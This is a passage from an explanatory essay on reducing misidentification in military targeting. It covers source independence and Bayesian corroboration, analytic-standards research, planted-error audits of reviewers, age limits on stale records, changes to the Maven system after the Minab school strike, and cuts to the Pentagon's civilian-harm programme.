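Each record should show when somebody last observed the person or place and where the information first came from. The date of the last review is no substitute. Staff revalidated the Minab record several times, so a screen that showed only the latest review would have made an old observation look new. Knowing the origin helps analysts recognize when two entries are copies of one report. Adding both details to new records takes little work, but finding them for thousands of old records takes a lot. Staff may also be unable to reach some of the evidence, since The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database.

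ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. It dates from 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence last reapproved it in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how finished reports must cite their sources. An icon on a map or a line in a target list may not count as a finished report, even if a commander relies on it as heavily as on one.

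ICD 203 also ties words to probabilities. For example, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Research from the National Intelligence University found that the directive had not defined levels of confidence, so agencies used them inconsistently. "High confidence" could mean three independent sources in one agency's report and one trusted informant in another's.

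### What a second source adds

Suppose one man in 100 in a district is a courier, so the odds that a given man is one are 1 to 99. A report then arrives that is 20 times more likely if he is a courier than if he isn't. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. A second report of the same strength, from an independent source, raises them to 400 to 99, or 80%. In the directive's terms, the second report moves the probability that he is a courier from "very unlikely" to the border between "likely" and "very likely".

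If both reports come from the same phone, the probability stays at 17%. The general rule is:

odds after both reports = starting odds × weight of the first × weight of the second *given the first*

Given the first report, the last weight is the chance of getting the second report if he is a courier, divided by the chance of getting it if he isn't. If the second report only repeats the first, both chances are 100% and the weight is 1.

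Many real sources fall between these extremes. Suppose each source identifies 80% of couriers and 4% of other men as couriers, which gives the same weight of 20. Some of the first source's mistakes have a cause, such as a lent SIM card, that always produces the same mistake in the second.

| Share of the first source's mistakes that also mislead the second | Weight of the second report | Probability that he is a courier |
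|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 24% |
| Second report only repeats the first | 1 | 17% |

Even a small overlap in the sources' mistakes sharply lowers the probability. In the second row, the sources are independent in nine mistakes out of ten, yet the probability falls from 80% to 54%. A reviewer who asks only whether the sources are "different" will miss this, so she should ask what single event could have made both wrong.

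A search that finds nothing is also evidence. If the second, fully independent source looked for signs that the man was a courier and found none, the probability that he was one would fall from 17% to about 4%. An office that files only positive reports loses this information.

Independent corroboration can take days or put an informant in danger, and sometimes no independent source exists. Without corroboration, the estimate should stay at 17%, however many entries the folder contains.

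### Looking for the innocent explanation

Searching for innocent explanations catches errors that more of the same evidence would only reinforce. For example, anyone who had looked for a real man called Zabet Amanullah would have found him. Checking a name or a building may take minutes, though a stranger's daily routine may take much longer.

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to make them fairer. Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that such an instruction did little to reduce bias when people evaluated studies of the death penalty. It worked much better to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. An analyst who suspects a man because of his visits could ask what she would expect to see if he were a plumber, and whether she would have counted the same visits against him.

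Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item fits each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table makes it easy to see, for example, that a man's repeated visits to a compound fit both the explanation that he is a courier and the explanation that he is a plumber.

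Trials of the method have had disappointing results. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. In a 2019 paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not, and reported mixed results. Trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a 2018 paper by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, analysts using the method were better at assessing which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall than analysts left to work as they liked. The 2018 and 2019 papers share two authors and may share participants, so they should not count as fully independent evidence against the method.

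The method can also overcount evidence in targeting. If five entries come from one phone, an analyst who gives each its own row will count the same evidence five times.

A statistical remedy did better in the 2018 paper. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A targeting office could do the same with separate estimates from several analysts, although averaging can't remove a mistake that every analyst took from the same folder.

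Dhami and Careless (2021) write in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* that structured techniques may be insufficient partly because they are not evidence-based. In an earlier study, they asked 144 British intelligence analysts to put six steps of a simple task in order, from understanding the request to reporting the conclusion. Only 16% gave the logical order. Many delayed or skipped planning, or interpreted results before processing the data, and neither training nor experience was associated with performance. Dhami and Careless also describe a study by Patterson and colleagues in which ten analysts searched 2,000 documents. Each analyst opened between 4 and 29 documents and relied heavily on no more than 4.

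One proposed remedy is a guide that prompts analysts at each step, for example to plan how they will challenge a theory before they look for support. This is sensible and takes little effort. But in the published test, 14 analysts gave detailed feedback on the guide's content, which doesn't show that the guide improves accuracy.

### Reviewers who are supposed to find errors

The experiments on accountability described earlier suggest that a reviewer should earn credit for finding errors rather than finishing folders. A reviewer credited only for objections could object to everything, so an office should also count the sound folders she wrongly rejects.

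Asking a colleague to argue the other side may not be enough. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that a genuine dissenter stimulated better thinking in a group than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. An independent reviewer with her own access to the evidence is therefore probably more useful than an analyst who takes the role briefly.

The US military calls such a challenger a red team. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm assigned red teams to help prevent mistaken identification, according to an evaluation by DoD OIG (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general. The Army reopened its red team school and ran a course of about six weeks in 2023, but it has since stopped funding the instructors.

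Planted errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. People need this practice because they tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent objects and full feedback helped people keep a better standard for deciding whether an object was there when the objects became rare again.

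Suppose an office adds 50 folders, each with a known error, to 1,000 real ones. The reviewers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, or 80%, and find another 40 errors in the real folders. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the real folders contained about 50 errors, and about ten got through. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could reasonably be anywhere from 66% to 90%, so between about four and about 20 real errors could have got through. At 20 minutes each, the extra folders take about 17 hours to review.

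The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are too easy to catch, such as a misspelt name. A better test would merge two men's records, or use an old picture of a barracks that has since become a clinic. The office must also run the exercise in a separate copy of the system so that an invented target can never reach a strike list.

Planted errors are useful in training too. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough. Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that one session with a training game reduced several biases, including confirmation bias, and that some of the benefit lasted two months. They measured this with written tests, which are very different from live targeting work.

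### Stopping when the data are too old

A building's record becomes less reliable with age, even if it was correct when written. If 2% of military sites change use each year, about 2% of one-year-old records will be wrong, 10% of five-year-old records and 18% of ten-year-old records. Phones change hands much more often, so an age limit that suits a barracks record would be far too long for a SIM card record.

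Unlike a warning, a stop blocks a target until someone acts. A reasonable rule would require a recent image or, if there isn't one, a written reason signed by a named senior officer. This will delay some valid targets. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly approved targets despite alerts about old data, which is evidence that a warning alone is too weak.

Kahn and colleagues describe a similar problem with cars. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla later made the alerts more prominent and began suspending Autosteer, an Autopilot feature, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Unlike an alert, a suspension stops the driver from using the feature, but when Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was not yet clear whether the changes worked.

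Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

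These changes address the right error. A check against public maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, might well have found the school. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so a mistake that one team finds in them could still mislead another. There are no public figures on how many outdated records the new checks miss or how many accurate ones they flag, and it is unclear whether a flag stops the targeting process.

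Someone also has to review the flags. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

### Auditing outcomes, and the staff to do it

An audit of outcomes catches errors that got past every other check, and only an audit can show whether those checks work. Auditors should choose strikes at random, because a review of complaints will miss villages where nobody complained. If they examined 100 random strikes and found ten wrong identifications, the true rate would probably lie between 5% and 18%. They should also follow up some targets that reviewers rejected, because an audit of strikes alone won't show how often reviewers turned down a correct identification.

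Larry Lewis, a civilian casualties researcher, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

On paper, the Pentagon has a policy for much of this. Federal law requires one, and in December 2023 the department issued Instruction 3000.17 on reducing and responding to civilian harm. The 2022 plan was supposed to put the policy into practice through 133 actions under 11 objectives, including a single database for reports of civilian harm.

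DoD OIG found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Then officials proposed large cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the military acted as if he had. The Army stopped funding the database, the plan's steering committee stopped meeting, and staff left or moved to other jobs. None of the objectives was complete by the end of September 2025. The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own policy.

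ProPublica put the original staff at about 200 and reported former employees' estimate that 90% of the mission was gone. For the Iran war, the military refilled "a handful" of the nine posts it had cut from Central Command's team of ten. Former staff said they would have begun checking the no-strike list months earlier. They are defending their old programme, but a simple calculation supports the need for an early start. Ten people working eight hours a day could spend 20 minutes on each of 5,000 records in about 21 working days, while one person would need more than 200.

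The Pentagon disputes parts of the finding. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal requirements, but the inspector general replied that it had supplied no new evidence for its objections. The department's policy chief rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. Others think the inspector general was too mild. An analysis in Just Security argues that the Pentagon *is* violating its policy and federal law. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith made a similar accusation to the Army's leadership. The former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the report a "whitewash".

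According to The Intercept (2026), the top commander of the Iran war said on the day the report came out that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The lost database could have helped corroborate such reports.

### Proposals for human control

Many proposals focus on keeping a person in charge. Human Rights Watch wants no targeting decision to rest solely on an AI recommendation. That is a reasonable minimum, but an officer who spends 20 seconds listening for a male voice could claim to meet it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A stronger rule would specify what the person must examine before approving.

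Kahn and colleagues, writing for CSET, recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interface design and regular reviews of policy as the technology changes. They point out that, in using their automated air defences, the Army leaned towards trusting the system and the Navy towards human judgment. Better software alone would not change these habits. A later CSET report recommends sending feedback from operations to software engineers, which would help with identification only if the military finds out which identifications were wrong.

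### Does slower review cost lives?

Critics of the civilian harm programme said extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. Slower review can lead to deaths. A missile launcher that escapes during a long check may fire on a city, and soldiers under attack can't wait for a second informant.

How much the delay matters depends on the target. Suppose one identification in ten is wrong and a wrong strike kills four civilians on average. A check that takes a day and catches 80% of errors saves an average of 0.32 lives per target (0.1 × 0.8 × 4). If a day's delay carries a 5% chance that a launcher will kill ten people, the expected loss is 0.5 lives, and the critics are right. If the target is a fixed barracks and the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.01 lives, and the check saves 32 times as many.

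A quick check can be worthwhile even for the launcher. In an invented example, a 20-minute check catches a fifth of errors and saves 0.08 lives on average, while the delay loses about 0.007 if the danger is spread evenly over the day. If the crew is already preparing to fire, the danger is more immediate, and the commander may have to act on what she has. One rule for every target therefore makes little sense. The objection that checks take too long is weakest for fixed sites such as the school in Minab, where a check would have mattered most.

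A wrong strike can also leave the real threat in place. In Kabul, ISIS-K fired its rockets the day after the mistaken strike. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentification wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual work. Crootof cites a study of special operations missions in which success rates rose as rates of civilian harm fell. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that protecting civilians generally hinders missions, but it doesn't prove that careful review makes them succeed, because better intelligence could have caused both trends.

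The Pentagon's case for speed rests largely on how many targets it can strike. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States hit ten times as many targets in a day as it could before. The reporter Jon Harper (2026) writes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Early strikes may have saved lives by destroying weapons, but outsiders can't count those lives, and the count of targets hit includes the school.

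According to O'Connor, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. For much of that war, then, a shortage of targets seems to have limited the military more than the time needed to check them did.
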